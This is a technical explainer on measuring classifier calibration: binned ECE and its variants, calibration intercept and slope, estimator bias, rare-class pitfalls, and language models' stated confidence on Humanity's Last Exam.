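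An error of a few percentage points in the estimated base rate matters much more when the class is rare. The estimate depends on how many unlabelled patients fall in the high-risk group, which varies by chance. If 1% of patients are ill, the standard error with 1,000 unlabelled patients is about 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the base rate. With 10,000 it is still 0.4 points. A hospital that tested a few thousand randomly chosen patients for the disease could estimate the base rate more precisely, and would not have to assume that its ill patients resemble those in the training data.

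## How reliability diagrams and binned calibration error are computed

The examples so far gave the true frequency of each class for every prediction. With real data, analysts have to estimate those frequencies from a limited number of test cases, usually by treating all the cases in a bin as if they had received the same prediction.

### Plotting frequencies against predictions

To draw a reliability diagram, an analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and sorts the test cases into them by predicted probability. Each nonempty bin gives one point, with the bin's mean predicted probability on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

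The predicted probability can be that of one class, such as illness, or it can be the confidence, which is the highest probability the classifier gave to any class. In the first case the observed frequency is the share of patients who are ill, and in the second it is the share of predictions that are right. The same error can fall on opposite sides of the diagonal in the two kinds of diagram. For example, the model trained with focal loss in the previous section predicted a risk of 28.7% for patients whose true risk was 8%. In a diagram for illness, the point for these patients is below the diagonal because the predicted risk is too high. In a diagram of confidence, it is above the diagonal because the model's confidence that they are healthy is 71.3%, but the prediction is right 92% of the time.

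Guo and colleagues used reliability diagrams to compare two networks on CIFAR-100. The points for a 5-layer network designed in 1998 lay roughly along the diagonal. A 110-layer network designed in 2016 was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They also found that batch normalization, a technique that speeds up training, slightly improved the accuracy of a 6-layer network but worsened its calibration.

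A reliability diagram does not show how many cases are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent half of the test set or only three cases. An example in the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* solves this problem by placing a histogram of the confidences above the plot.

### Averaging the gaps

Suppose a binary classifier makes 1,000 predictions, and their confidences fall into three bins:

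| Cases | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Gap times share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.005 |

Binned ECE, the usual estimate of expected calibration error, is the average size of the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

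Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number, and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. In the example, the binned ECE is 0.030 + 0.030 + 0.005 = 0.065. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced the measure in 2015, and Sakai (2024) describes it as probably the most widely used measure of calibration.

The same table gives three other summaries. The maximum gap is 0.10, from the middle bin. Guo and colleagues suggest this measure for high-risk applications, where the worst error may matter more than the average one. The signed average, which keeps the minus sign in the last row, is 0.055 towards overconfidence. It equals the overall mean confidence (0.862) minus the overall accuracy (0.807), so it can be calculated without bins. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap,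 which is 0.069.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) notes that the RMS error is never smaller than the binned ECE from the same bins. The binned ECE, in turn, is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed average. *AugMix* (2019) points out that the squared RMS error corresponds to the calibration error in the Brier score. If all the cases in each bin have the same confidence, the Brier score in the example is 0.141, of which 0.00475, or about 3%, is calibration error.

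How the gaps are measured affects which bin looks most in need of correction. The bin of 600 cases accounts for 46% of the binned ECE but only 32% of the squared error, because squaring gives more weight to the larger gap in the middle bin. Under log loss, the same bin accounts for 69% of the calibration error. Its predictions give the other class a probability of 3%, but that class is correct 8% of the time, and log loss is sensitive to the ratio between the two. A classifier can therefore have a small binned ECE and still lose a lot of log-likelihood through miscalibration.

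This difference is especially large for rare classes. If 1% of patients are ill and a classifier gives everyone a risk of zero, its binned ECE is only 0.01, although its NLL is infinite. The previous section's model, retrained on balanced data, has a binned ECE of 0.24 for illness but a finite NLL of 0.391.

### Where to put the bins

Equal-width bins work badly when most predictions are close together. In the example from earlier sections, a tenth of the patients have a risk of 8% and the rest have a risk of 0.222%. If a model predicts 4.6% for the first group and 0.6% for the second, all the patients fall into the lowest of ten equal-width bins. The mean prediction and the observed frequency in that bin are both 1%, so the binned ECE is zero. Yet the model underestimates the high-risk group's risk by almost half and nearly triples the low-risk group's.

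Equal-count bins solve this problem. The analyst sorts the cases by predicted probability and puts the same number in each bin. With ten bins, the top one contains exactly the high-risk group, and the binned ECE is 0.0068. But these bins can be wide where predictions are sparse. If only 50 of 10,000 patients had predicted risks between 20% and 90%, a bin of 1,000 would combine all of them with hundreds of patients at much lower risk.

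The number of bins matters because gaps in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. If the three-bin example used two equal-width bins instead, every case would fall in the upper one, since a binary classifier's confidence is at least 0.5. The binned ECE would then be 0.055, the same as the signed average. Splitting a bin never lowers the binned ECE on the same test cases, but smaller bins contain more chance variation. The estimate can be too high or too low, depending on the number of bins and cases. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*.

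Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, tested how much the number of bins affects comparisons between methods. They ranked several recalibration methods on CIFAR-10 using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the average agreement between rankings was 0.59 for measures with equal-count bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins. Even with equal-count bins, the number of bins often changed the ranking. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also describes equal-count measures as more robust to the number of bins.

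### Which probabilities to compare

With more than two classes, binned ECE normally uses only the confidence in the top class. It doesn't measure the calibration of the other probabilities, which may matter to a doctor who wants to know the second most likely diagnosis. Binned ECE also combines predictions of common and rare classes. In the first section's example, where every prediction had a confidence of 0.8, the accuracy was 82% on 900 predictions of a common class and 62% on 100 predictions of a rare one. The two errors cancel out, so the top-label ECE is zero.

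Nixon and colleagues consider a class-conditional version that calculates the error separately for each predicted class and then averages over classes. In this example the errors are 0.02 and 0.18, so the average is 0.10. They also propose a classwise measure, which they call static calibration error, that uses every class's predicted probability for every case:

$$\text{classwise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b}\frac{n_{bk}}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{freq}(b,k)-\mathrm{conf}(b,k)\big|$$

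For each class $k$, the analyst sorts all $N$ cases into bins by their predicted probability of that class. Bin $b$ contains $n_{bk}$ cases, $\mathrm{conf}(b,k)$ is their mean predicted probability of class $k$, and $\mathrm{freq}(b,k)$ is the share of them that belong to class $k$. In the example, treated as a two-class problem, the common class has a predicted probability of 0.8 and a frequency of 0.82 in 900 cases, and a predicted probability of 0.2 and a frequency of 0.38 in the other 100. The weighted gaps add up to 0.036 for each of the two classes, so the classwise ECE is 0.036.

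Each bin in this formula should include cases regardless of their true class. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) describes $n_{bk}$ as the number of samples "of the $j^{th}$ class" in a bin, using $j$ as the class index. If that meant only cases whose true class is $j$, the observed frequency would always be 100%.

Classwise and top-label ECE are on different scales. The error for one class is at most that class's share of the test set plus its mean predicted probability. The shares and the mean probabilities each add up to 1 over all classes, so classwise ECE, which averages the errors over the $K$ classes, is at most $2/K$. With 100 classes, this maximum is 0.02, which would be a good top-label ECE.

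The classwise average gives every class the same weight, but a rare class can still have little effect on it. In the long-tailed dataset described earlier, the smallest class makes up 0.046% of the images. If a classifier always gave this class a probability of zero, its calibration error for the class would equal the class's share of the test set. That error would be 0.00046 on a natural test set and 0.01 on a balanced one.

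Small probabilities also cause a problem when there are many classes. Each image gets a probability for every class, and most of these are close to zero, so equal-count bins mostly divide up tiny probabilities. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001, but for a rare class this can remove important errors. A threshold of 0.01 would exclude every patient with a predicted risk of 0.222%, including a fifth of all the ill patients.

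Measuring full calibration would need a bin for each probability vector. Even with every probability rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible vectors with 3 classes and 92,378 with 10. The weaker forms, classwise and top-label calibration, can disagree. For example, the 40 cases from Silva Filho and colleagues in the first section have a classwise ECE of zero but a top-label ECE of 0.025.

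### How the choices change rankings

Nixon and colleagues show the effect of these choices with histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces each prediction in a bin with the accuracy observed in that bin on held-out data. One version uses the same bins for all classes and the other fits separate bins for each predicted class. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, the results were:

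| | No recalibration | Histogram binning | Histogram binning by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-label ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| Class-conditional ECE | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Ordinary histogram binning reduced top-label ECE by 78% but class-conditional ECE by only 19%. The version with separate bins increased top-label ECE but had the lowest class-conditional ECE of the three. Each method did best on the measure that matched its way of grouping predictions. With 1,000 classes, each class has few images per bin, so chance probably accounts for part of the class-conditional errors.

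Nixon and colleagues also ranked eight recalibration methods for one network on CIFAR-10 using 32 versions of calibration error. Temperature scaling came first by standard binned ECE but fourth by classwise ECE. Histogram binning by class came first by classwise ECE, sixth by standard binned ECE and last by RMS error with equal-count bins. The ranks do not show how large the differences were, so some methods that changed order may have performed almost equally well.

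They recommend equal-count bins, separate treatment of classes and squared gaps. The evidence for squaring is mixed. On CIFAR-10, measures with squared gaps ranked ten networks more consistently than those with absolute gaps (0.60 against 0.43). The same was true on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but on the handwritten digits of MNIST the measures with squared gaps were less consistent (0.19 against 0.35). Even consistent measures could agree on a wrong ranking.

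Papers now often report several versions of binned calibration error. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), for example, reports top-label ECE with 15 equal-width bins, adaptive calibration error (ACE) with equal-count bins, and classwise ECE. But papers don't always use these names consistently. That paper computes ACE only from the confidence in the top class, while Nixon and colleagues, who introduced the name, average it over the probabilities of all classes. ACE values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same formula.

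### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical researchers often describe calibration with two numbers that need no bins. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, explain how to obtain them by fitting two logistic regressions to the test set. If $\ell$ is the logit of a patient's predicted risk, the regressions are

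$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(Y=1) = a + \ell$$

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(Y=1) = a' + b\,\ell$$

The first regression estimates only the calibration intercept $a$, the constant that would make the average predicted risk equal the observed rate. The intercept is negative when the predictions are too high on average and positive when they are too low. The second regression estimates the calibration slope $b$, which is below 1 when the predictions are too extreme and above 1 when they are too close together. A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

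In the earlier examples, the intercept and slope reflect different faults. The model retrained on balanced data has an intercept of −4.595, which is $-\ln 99$, and a slope of 1, so it needs only prior correction. Classifier M, which assigned a probability of 0.99 when it should have assigned 0.90, has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.48, the reciprocal of the temperature (2.09) that corrects its overconfidence.

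The focal-loss model has a slope of about 2.7 because its predictions are too close to 50%. When only 1% of patients are ill, this also makes the average predicted risk far too high, so the calibration intercept is about −2.6. The constant $a'$ in the second regression is close to zero because multiplying the logits by the slope is enough to correct both faults. Anyone who reported $a'$ as the calibration intercept would wrongly conclude that the average predicted risk was right.

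Van den Goorbergh and colleagues applied both regressions to models that predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In the training data, 518 of 2,695 tumours were malignant. A logistic regression trained on these data had an intercept of 0.06 and a slope of 0.99 on the test set. After undersampling to equal class sizes, the intercept was −1.50 (95% confidence interval −1.72 to −1.28), which means that a predicted risk of 50% should be about 18%. Prior correction gives an expected intercept of $-\ln(2177/518)$, or −1.44, so the change in class shares explains nearly all of the error. The slope fell to 0.85. Undersampling had left only 1,036 patients for training, and van den Goorbergh and colleagues attribute slopes below 1 in their study to overfitting.

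An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee calibration. The regressions fit a straight line on the logit scale, so a model's predictions could be too high at some risks and too low at others and still give these values.

### Stated confidence in language models

The same methods work when a language model outputs an answer with a stated confidence that it is right. The two classes are then right and wrong answers, the predicted probability is the stated confidence, and the base rate is the model's accuracy. On a very hard test, right answers are the rare class.

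Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions with definite answers. The 2025 paper of the same name describes a prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Another language model judges whether the answer is correct, and the researchers calculate the RMS calibration error with code from an earlier project by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. *AugMix* describes this kind of calculation, with answers sorted by confidence and grouped into bins of 100, which would give 25 bins for the full benchmark.

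The paper reports accuracies of 2.7% to 13.4% and calibration errors of 73 to 89 percentage points for eight models. In late 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The calibration errors listed for nine of the ten most accurate models ranged from 20 to 57.

Higher accuracy alone can lower the calibration error. GPT-4o, the least accurate of the original eight models, was right 2.7% of the time and had an error of 89. A model with that accuracy would have the same error if it stated about 92% confidence in every answer. A model that was right 54.8% of the time and stated 94% confidence in every answer would have an error of 39, the same as the leader's. The fall from 89 to 39 is therefore not evidence that newer models are better at recognizing their own mistakes.

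Calibration errors are easier to compare between models with equal accuracy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46.4% of the questions correctly and had an error of 51, the same as if it had stated 97% confidence on every question. Another model on the Scale Labs leaderboard had almost the same accuracy, 46.5%, but an error of only 20. Its average confidence must have been much lower, because average confidence minus accuracy cannot be larger than the RMS error. But its calibration error does not show whether it was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that stated 46.5% confidence on every question would have an error of zero and give no information about which answers to trust.

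In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that o3 had a calibration error of 34, compared with 83 for the older o1. The confidences o3 stated were spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, whereas o1's were nearly always very high. When they sorted o3's answers into ten equal-width confidence bins, they saw no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy. Replacing o3's stated confidences with random numbers raised the error only to 36. (At o3's accuracy of 20.3%, evenly spread random confidences should give an error of about 41, so 36 looks too low.) They concluded that o3 had a lower error than o1 mainly because it stated lower confidences.

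The published errors also seem slightly too small. Han and colleagues report an average confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8.0% for o1, so its RMS error should be at least 85, but they report 83. Omitting one of the 25 bins from the calculation would produce a difference of about this size, which is too small to affect their conclusions.

The way researchers selected the questions also contributes to the large errors. Before accepting a question, they tested it on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. This works like undersampling the class of right answers. Suppose a model is calibrated on all the submitted questions, and the filter keeps every question the model gets wrong but only one in twenty of those it gets right. On the remaining questions that it answers with 70% confidence, the model would be right only about 10% of the time. The effect should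 be weaker for newer models, which weren't used in the selection. Mistakes in the answer key also raise the error of any model that confidently gives the true answer.

The calibration error of a model's stated confidence can also depend on the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Han and colleagues found that o3 was right 96.7% of the time but its stated confidence averaged 84%, with a calibration error of 24. When they asked it to explain its confidence as well as its answer, it did not give the explanation, but its average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell to 9, while its accuracy hardly changed. The calibration error therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and set of questions.

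### What each measure compares and ignores

None of the measures below includes refinement error.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | Mean prediction and observed frequency in each bin | Number of cases in each bin, unless a histogram is added |
| Top-label binned ECE | Confidence and accuracy, using absolute gaps | Probabilities of other classes, differences between predicted classes, direction of the gaps |
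| RMS calibration error | Confidence and accuracy, using squared gaps | The same as top-label binned ECE |
| Maximum gap | Confidence and accuracy in the worst bin | All other bins, and the number of cases in the worst one |
| Signed average | Overall mean confidence and overall accuracy | Overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out |
| Class-conditional ECE | Confidence and accuracy for each predicted class | Probabilities of classes that were not predicted |
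| Classwise ECE | Predicted probability and frequency of every class | Whether probabilities are right in combination; most of the relative error on rare classes |
| Calibration intercept | Average predicted risk and observed rate | Errors at different risks that cancel out |
| Calibration slope | Spread of predicted log-odds and the spread that best fits the outcomes | Average level of risk, and errors that do not follow a straight line |
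| RMS error of stated confidence | A language model's stated confidence and its accuracy | Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and how another prompt would change it |

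## How binned calibration error goes wrong

Chance variation within bins makes binned calibration error overestimate the true error, and errors that cancel within a bin make it underestimate the true error. For rare classes, even an exact calibration error can be misleading.

### Noise in the bins

Suppose a binary classifier is perfectly calibrated and its predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it is tested on 1,000 cases with ten equal-width bins, each bin has about 100 cases. In the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, each outcome has a variance of about 0.247 around its prediction, so the gap between the observed frequency and the mean prediction has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.247/100}$, or 0.050. A normally distributed error with standard error $\sigma$ has an average absolute value of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about $0.80\sigma$. The measured gap in this bin therefore averages 0.040 in absolute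 value, although the true gap is zero. In each of the two outermost bins, where outcomes are more predictable, it averages 0.017.

Averaged over all ten bins, the expected binned ECE is 0.032. For $B$ bins and $N$ cases, the same calculation gives approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{binned ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\tfrac{\pi}{8}\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac{B}{N}} \approx 0.31\sqrt{\tfrac{B}{N}}$$

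where $\pi/8$ is the average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over predictions from 0 to 1. Reducing this noise to 0.01 with ten bins takes about 10,000 cases.

For squared gaps, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) derives the exact expected error for the same classifier. With $B$ bins and $N$ cases, it is $B/(6N)$ times a factor that is practically 1 unless bins are likely to be empty. Ten bins and 1,000 cases therefore give an RMS calibration error of 0.041. If an analyst adds bins in proportion to the number of cases, the expected error does not shrink as the test set grows. At 20 cases per bin, the expected squared error stays at 1/120, an RMS error of 0.09. Chatterjee and Barber found a persistent upward bias of this kind with 20 cases per bin on four language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative.

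Noise inflates binned ECE most when the true calibration error is small. If a bin has a true gap of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.04, noise shrinks the observed gap about as often as it enlarges it, and the average observed gap is still 0.100. When the true gap is zero, noise can only enlarge it. Roelofs and colleagues confirmed this in simulations based on the outputs of real image classifiers, where the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Binned ECE therefore understates the differences between well-calibrated models. With ten bins and 1,000 cases, a classifier with a true gap of 0.03 in every bin would have a binned ECE of about 0.04, only 0.01 higher than that of a perfectly calibrated one.

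In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues tested how often an analyst would detect miscalibration with a 5% false alarm rate. Reliably detecting a true error of 2 percentage points required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 10 points to be detected reliably. They also warn against training methods that estimate calibration error on small batches. With 128 cases in ten bins, the calibrated classifier described above would have an ECE of about 0.09 from noise alone.

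Noise and other biases can also lead to the wrong choice of recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues used the standard measure, with 15 equal-width bins, to choose among three methods for each of ten image classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers. That estimate came from smooth curves fitted to the data, so it could be wrong too. Equal-count bins gave consistently less biased estimates than equal-width ones, mainly because most confidences were close to 1, which left the lower equal-width bins nearly empty.

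Berta and colleagues describe binned ECE as the result of fitting a recalibration function, constant within each bin, on the test set itself. The function fits the chance variation in the test labels, and this is counted as miscalibration. They also prove that no unbiased estimator of calibration error exists, even in a very simple setting. For absolute gaps, if a classifier always predicts 0.5 and the true frequency is $c$, the true error is $|c-0.5|$. Any estimator's expected value on $N$ cases is a polynomial in $c$, which cannot equal $|c-0.5|$ everywhere because $|c-0.5|$ has a kink at 0.5.

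### Better scores for less informative forecasts

A forecast that gives everyone the base rate has no calibration error. On a finite test set, it can have a lower binned ECE than an informative forecast whose true calibration error is also zero. The table compares three perfectly calibrated forecasts for the same population, in which risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Binned ECE is averaged over test sets of 1,000 cases, using ten equal-width bins.

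| Forecast | Accuracy | NLL | Binned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each case's exact risk | 75% | 0.500 | 0.032 |
| 0.25 for risks below one half, 0.75 for the rest | 75% | 0.562 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 50% | 0.693 | 0.013 |

Binned ECE ranks the constant forecast ahead of the exact risks, the reverse of their order under NLL. The constant forecast puts all 1,000 cases in one bin, where the observed frequency is a precise estimate. The exact risks spread the cases over ten bins of about 100 each, so the observed frequencies are noisier, and that noise raises the ECE.

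This favors recalibration methods that merge predictions. Histogram binning, for example, fits the same bin frequencies that binned ECE uses, and binned ECE does not measure the information lost by merging. Fitting the method and measuring the error on the same cases with the same bins gives a binned ECE of exactly zero, however noisy the fitted frequencies are. Separate test data remove this guarantee, but merging still reduces the noise. A comparison of recalibration methods therefore also needs a proper score, which would reflect the lost information.

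### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose a bin covers predictions from 0.6 to 0.7. Half of its cases have a prediction of 0.62 and an outcome frequency of 0.72. The other half have a prediction of 0.68 and a frequency of 0.58. The mean prediction and the overall frequency are both 0.65, so the bin's calibration error is zero, although every prediction is 0.10 away from the outcome frequency for its half.

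*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that, with unlimited data, binning can make the measured calibration error lower than the true error but never higher. It also proves that for any set of bins and any continuous classifier that never repeats a prediction, there is a population where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

In such populations, the outcome frequency must rise and fall rapidly as the prediction increases. In an example by Chatterjee and Barber, the frequency alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the prediction, completing $m$ cycles over the classifier's range. With $B$ bins, the binned measure captures at most $B/m$ of the squared error, or 1% with ten bins and 1,000 cycles. But Chatterjee and Barber consider such patterns unusual, because ordinary classifiers usually have smooth or steadily rising calibration curves. Roelofs and colleagues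 argue that training by log-likelihood should produce rising curves.

Errors can cancel even without a strange curve. In the previous section's example with two risk groups, the true risk rose with the prediction, but the errors cancelled in the lowest equal-width bin. This is likely to be a problem for rare classes, because most of their predictions fall in that bin.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* looked for hidden calibration error in a recalibrated ImageNet classifier, measuring it on 25,000 images. The RMS calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as large with finer bins. But using more bins also adds noise. With 100 bins and 25,000 images, noise alone would produce an RMS error of roughly 0.02 in a plain estimate, so a rise like this is convincing only if the estimate corrects for noise.

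### Large jumps from tiny changes

Even the true calibration error can jump when predictions barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case. Suppose patients of kind A are always healthy and patients of kind B are always ill. A classifier that gives everyone a 50% risk is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives kind A a risk of 49.9% and kind B a risk of 50.1%, the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.499.

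The NLL falls only from 0.693 to 0.691. Before the change, all of it is refinement error, because the predictions do not distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. Afterwards, all of it is calibration error, because the predictions identify who is ill and recalibration could turn them into probabilities of 0 and 1. The second classifier is therefore more useful, although its calibration error is much worse.

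Binning does not reliably smooth out the jump. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two predictions and gives a binned ECE of 0.499, while fifteen bins put both predictions in the middle bin and give an ECE of zero. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes how the result alternates between even and odd numbers of bins. It argues that the jump reflects a deeper problem with ECE, since a large value might disappear after a negligible change to the predictions.

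For populations made up of separate kinds of case, *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proves that the calibration error can jump only where a classifier gives the same probability to cases of different kinds. Most neural networks rarely repeat a prediction exactly, but decision trees, histogram binning and language models that state round-number confidences often do.

### Why no sample is large enough

With continuous predictions, no estimator can be accurate for every population, whatever the sample size. Chatterjee and Barber state this precisely for the squared calibration error, adapting a theorem from *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Suppose a classifier can output every probability in some interval around $c$, and let $\hat{E}_N$ be any estimator computed from $N$ cases. Then

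$$\sup_P\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat{E}_N]-\mathbb{E}_P\big[(C-f(X))^2\big]\Big| \;\ge\; \frac{c(1-c)}{2}$$

where the supremum is over all populations $P$. The bound does not depend on $N$. At $c = 0.5$ it is 0.125, which is half the squared error of a classifier that always says 0.5 about outcomes it could have predicted with certainty.

This number comes from comparing two populations in which all predictions are extremely close to 0.5. In the first, each patient's illness is a coin toss, so the squared calibration error is practically zero. In the second, the exact prediction determines the outcome: a patient with a prediction of 0.500012 is ill, one with 0.500013 is healthy, and so on in no discernible pattern. The squared calibration error is then about 0.25. Because no two patients in either population have the same prediction, samples from the two look the same. Any estimator must therefore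 give the same answer on average for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.125 for one of them.

Nobody expects real patients to resemble the second population, but the theorem shows that ruling it out requires an assumption that the data cannot confirm. The usual assumption is that outcome frequencies change smoothly with the prediction. Under this assumption, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) bounds the error of binned ECE by the sum of a binning term, which shrinks as $1/B$, and a sampling term, which grows as $\sqrt{B/N}$. The bound shrinks fastest when the number of bins $B$ grows as the cube root of the number of cases $N$. It then shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

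The theorem does not apply to a classifier with only a few possible outputs, because each output then recurs often enough to measure how frequently the event occurs when the classifier gives it. The theorem also allows estimates to converge to the right answer for a given classifier and population, and Chatterjee and Barber prove that their measure, rankECE, does converge. But without assumptions, nobody can tell how many cases are enough for an accurate estimate.

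### Small calibration errors for rare classes

Suppose 1% of patients are ill and a forecast gives everyone a risk of 0.1%. The forecast understates the risk tenfold, and its NLL is 25% higher than the base-rate forecast's, as an earlier table showed. But its ECE is only 0.009, which would usually count as excellent calibration. If half the patients were ill, a forecast of 50.9% for everyone would have the same ECE, but its NLL would be only 0.02% higher than the base-rate forecast's.

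ECE measures absolute differences in probability, so underestimating a rare risk can never produce a large value. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that is based on statistical tests and whose scale does not depend on class imbalance.

Wrong labels can produce errors of the same size. Hanada and Futami show that if annotators mislabel healthy cases at a rate $a$ and correctly label ill ones at a rate $b$, the expected frequency of positive labels is $a + (b-a)c$, where $c$ is the true frequency. With $a = 1\%$, $b = 90\%$ and a true base rate of 1%, about 1.9% of patients have a positive label. A correct forecast of 1% for everyone would then appear to have an ECE of 0.009, the same as the forecast that is actually wrong by a factor of ten. Testing more patients would not remove this bias, and Hanada and Futami note that a majority vote among annotators generally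 does not either.

Classwise ECE is at most $2/K$ for $K$ classes, so it looks small when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, a classifier that was certain about every image and wrong every time would score 0.002, the maximum. A value of 0.001 may look negligible but is half of the worst possible score. Berta and colleagues sum the errors over classes instead of averaging them, which makes the maximum 2 for any number of classes.

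Common classes dominate top-label ECE. In the 100-class dataset from earlier sections, the 30 tail classes make up about 3% of the images. Suppose a classifier predicts a tail class for 3% of the images in a natural test set and is overconfident by 50 percentage points on those images. If these predictions had their own bins, they would add 0.015 to the ECE. Overconfidence of about 1.5 points on the other predictions would add the same amount.

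Measuring each class separately avoids this but leaves very few cases per bin. *Beyond calibration* (2022) cites this difficulty as a reason machine learning researchers use the weaker top-label definition. A balanced test set of 10,000 images has 100 per class. With 15 bins per class, a perfectly calibrated classifier that predicts each class 100 times, with evenly spread confidences, would still show an average error of about 0.12. Reducing that error to 0.03 would take about 1,000 cases and ten bins for each class. The smallest class makes up 0.046% of the natural distribution, so a test set drawn from it would need about 2.2 million images to contain 1,000 from that class.

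Binary problems with a rare outcome have the same difficulty, although the noise looks small in absolute terms. If a bin holds 1,000 patients with a true risk of 0.222%, the number who are ill averages about 2.2, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A model that predicted half the true risk for these patients would often appear correct.

### Why grouping by true class does not measure calibration

If we study a rare class by computing binned calibration error only on patients who are ill, the result does not measure calibration. The observed frequency is 100% in every bin, so the error is 100% minus the average predicted risk. A doctor cannot select patients by their true class, because that is what the model is meant to predict.

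A perfectly calibrated model can have an enormous error by this method. In the model with two risk groups, 80% of ill patients have a predicted risk of 8% and the other 20% have one of 0.222%. Their average is 6.4%, so the error for ill patients is 93.6 percentage points. The error for healthy patients, which is their average predicted risk, is 0.9 points. Such a difference is unavoidable. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proves that a calibrated classifier satisfies

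$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}[1-f(X)\mid \text{ill}] = (1-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid \text{healthy}]$$

where $\mu$ is the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the average error for ill patients must be 99 times the average error for healthy ones, unless both are zero. The imbalance between the two errors comes from the base rate, and their size shows how well the model separates the groups.

In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) study the squared version of these errors, averaging $(1-f(X))^2$ over positive cases and $f(X)^2$ over negative ones. For a correct base-rate forecast of 1%, the average is 0.98 over positive cases and 0.0001 over negative ones. They call these averages calibration errors and recommend them as a summary that does not depend on prevalence, but acknowledge that the averages mix calibration with sharpness.

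Their own results suggest a stronger objection. They prove that a model that gives the same prediction to some positive and some negative cases can be perfectly calibrated at only one base rate. A measure that stays the same when the base rate changes therefore cannot show whether such a model is calibrated. These errors are more like recall and specificity, the shares of positive and negative cases that a classifier gets right. If all predictions are 0 or 1, subtracting the errors from 1 gives recall and specificity.

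### A clinical study that grouped patients by true class

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records, chest X-rays or both. They concluded that low overall calibration errors hid severe miscalibration, mainly overconfidence on underrepresented classes. Averaged over the conditions, the three main models had these errors, in percentage points:

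| Model | Overall ECE | ECE for patients with the condition | ECE for patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 1.42 | 60.35 | 14.27 |
| Chest X-rays | 9.41 | 54.67 | 5.74 |
| Both (MedFuse) | 2.08 | 49.20 | 8.86 |

The paper first defines class-dependent calibration error by grouping cases by predicted class, which would be legitimate. But its formula uses only cases whose true label is the class in question, so the large errors in the third column are not evidence of miscalibration.

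A clear example is "other upper respiratory disease", which was present in 6.29% of the training cases. The model based on health records had an error of 91.94 points for patients with the condition and 6.23 for those without it. Forecasting 6.29% for everyone would have given errors of 93.71 and 6.29. If the base rate was similar in the test set, the model's errors also satisfy the equation for calibrated classifiers almost exactly, since 6.29% of 91.94 is 5.78 and 93.71% of 6.23 is 5.84. Both errors stayed the same when Lechuga López and colleagues switched to equal-count bins, as expected if every patient in a group has the same outcome.

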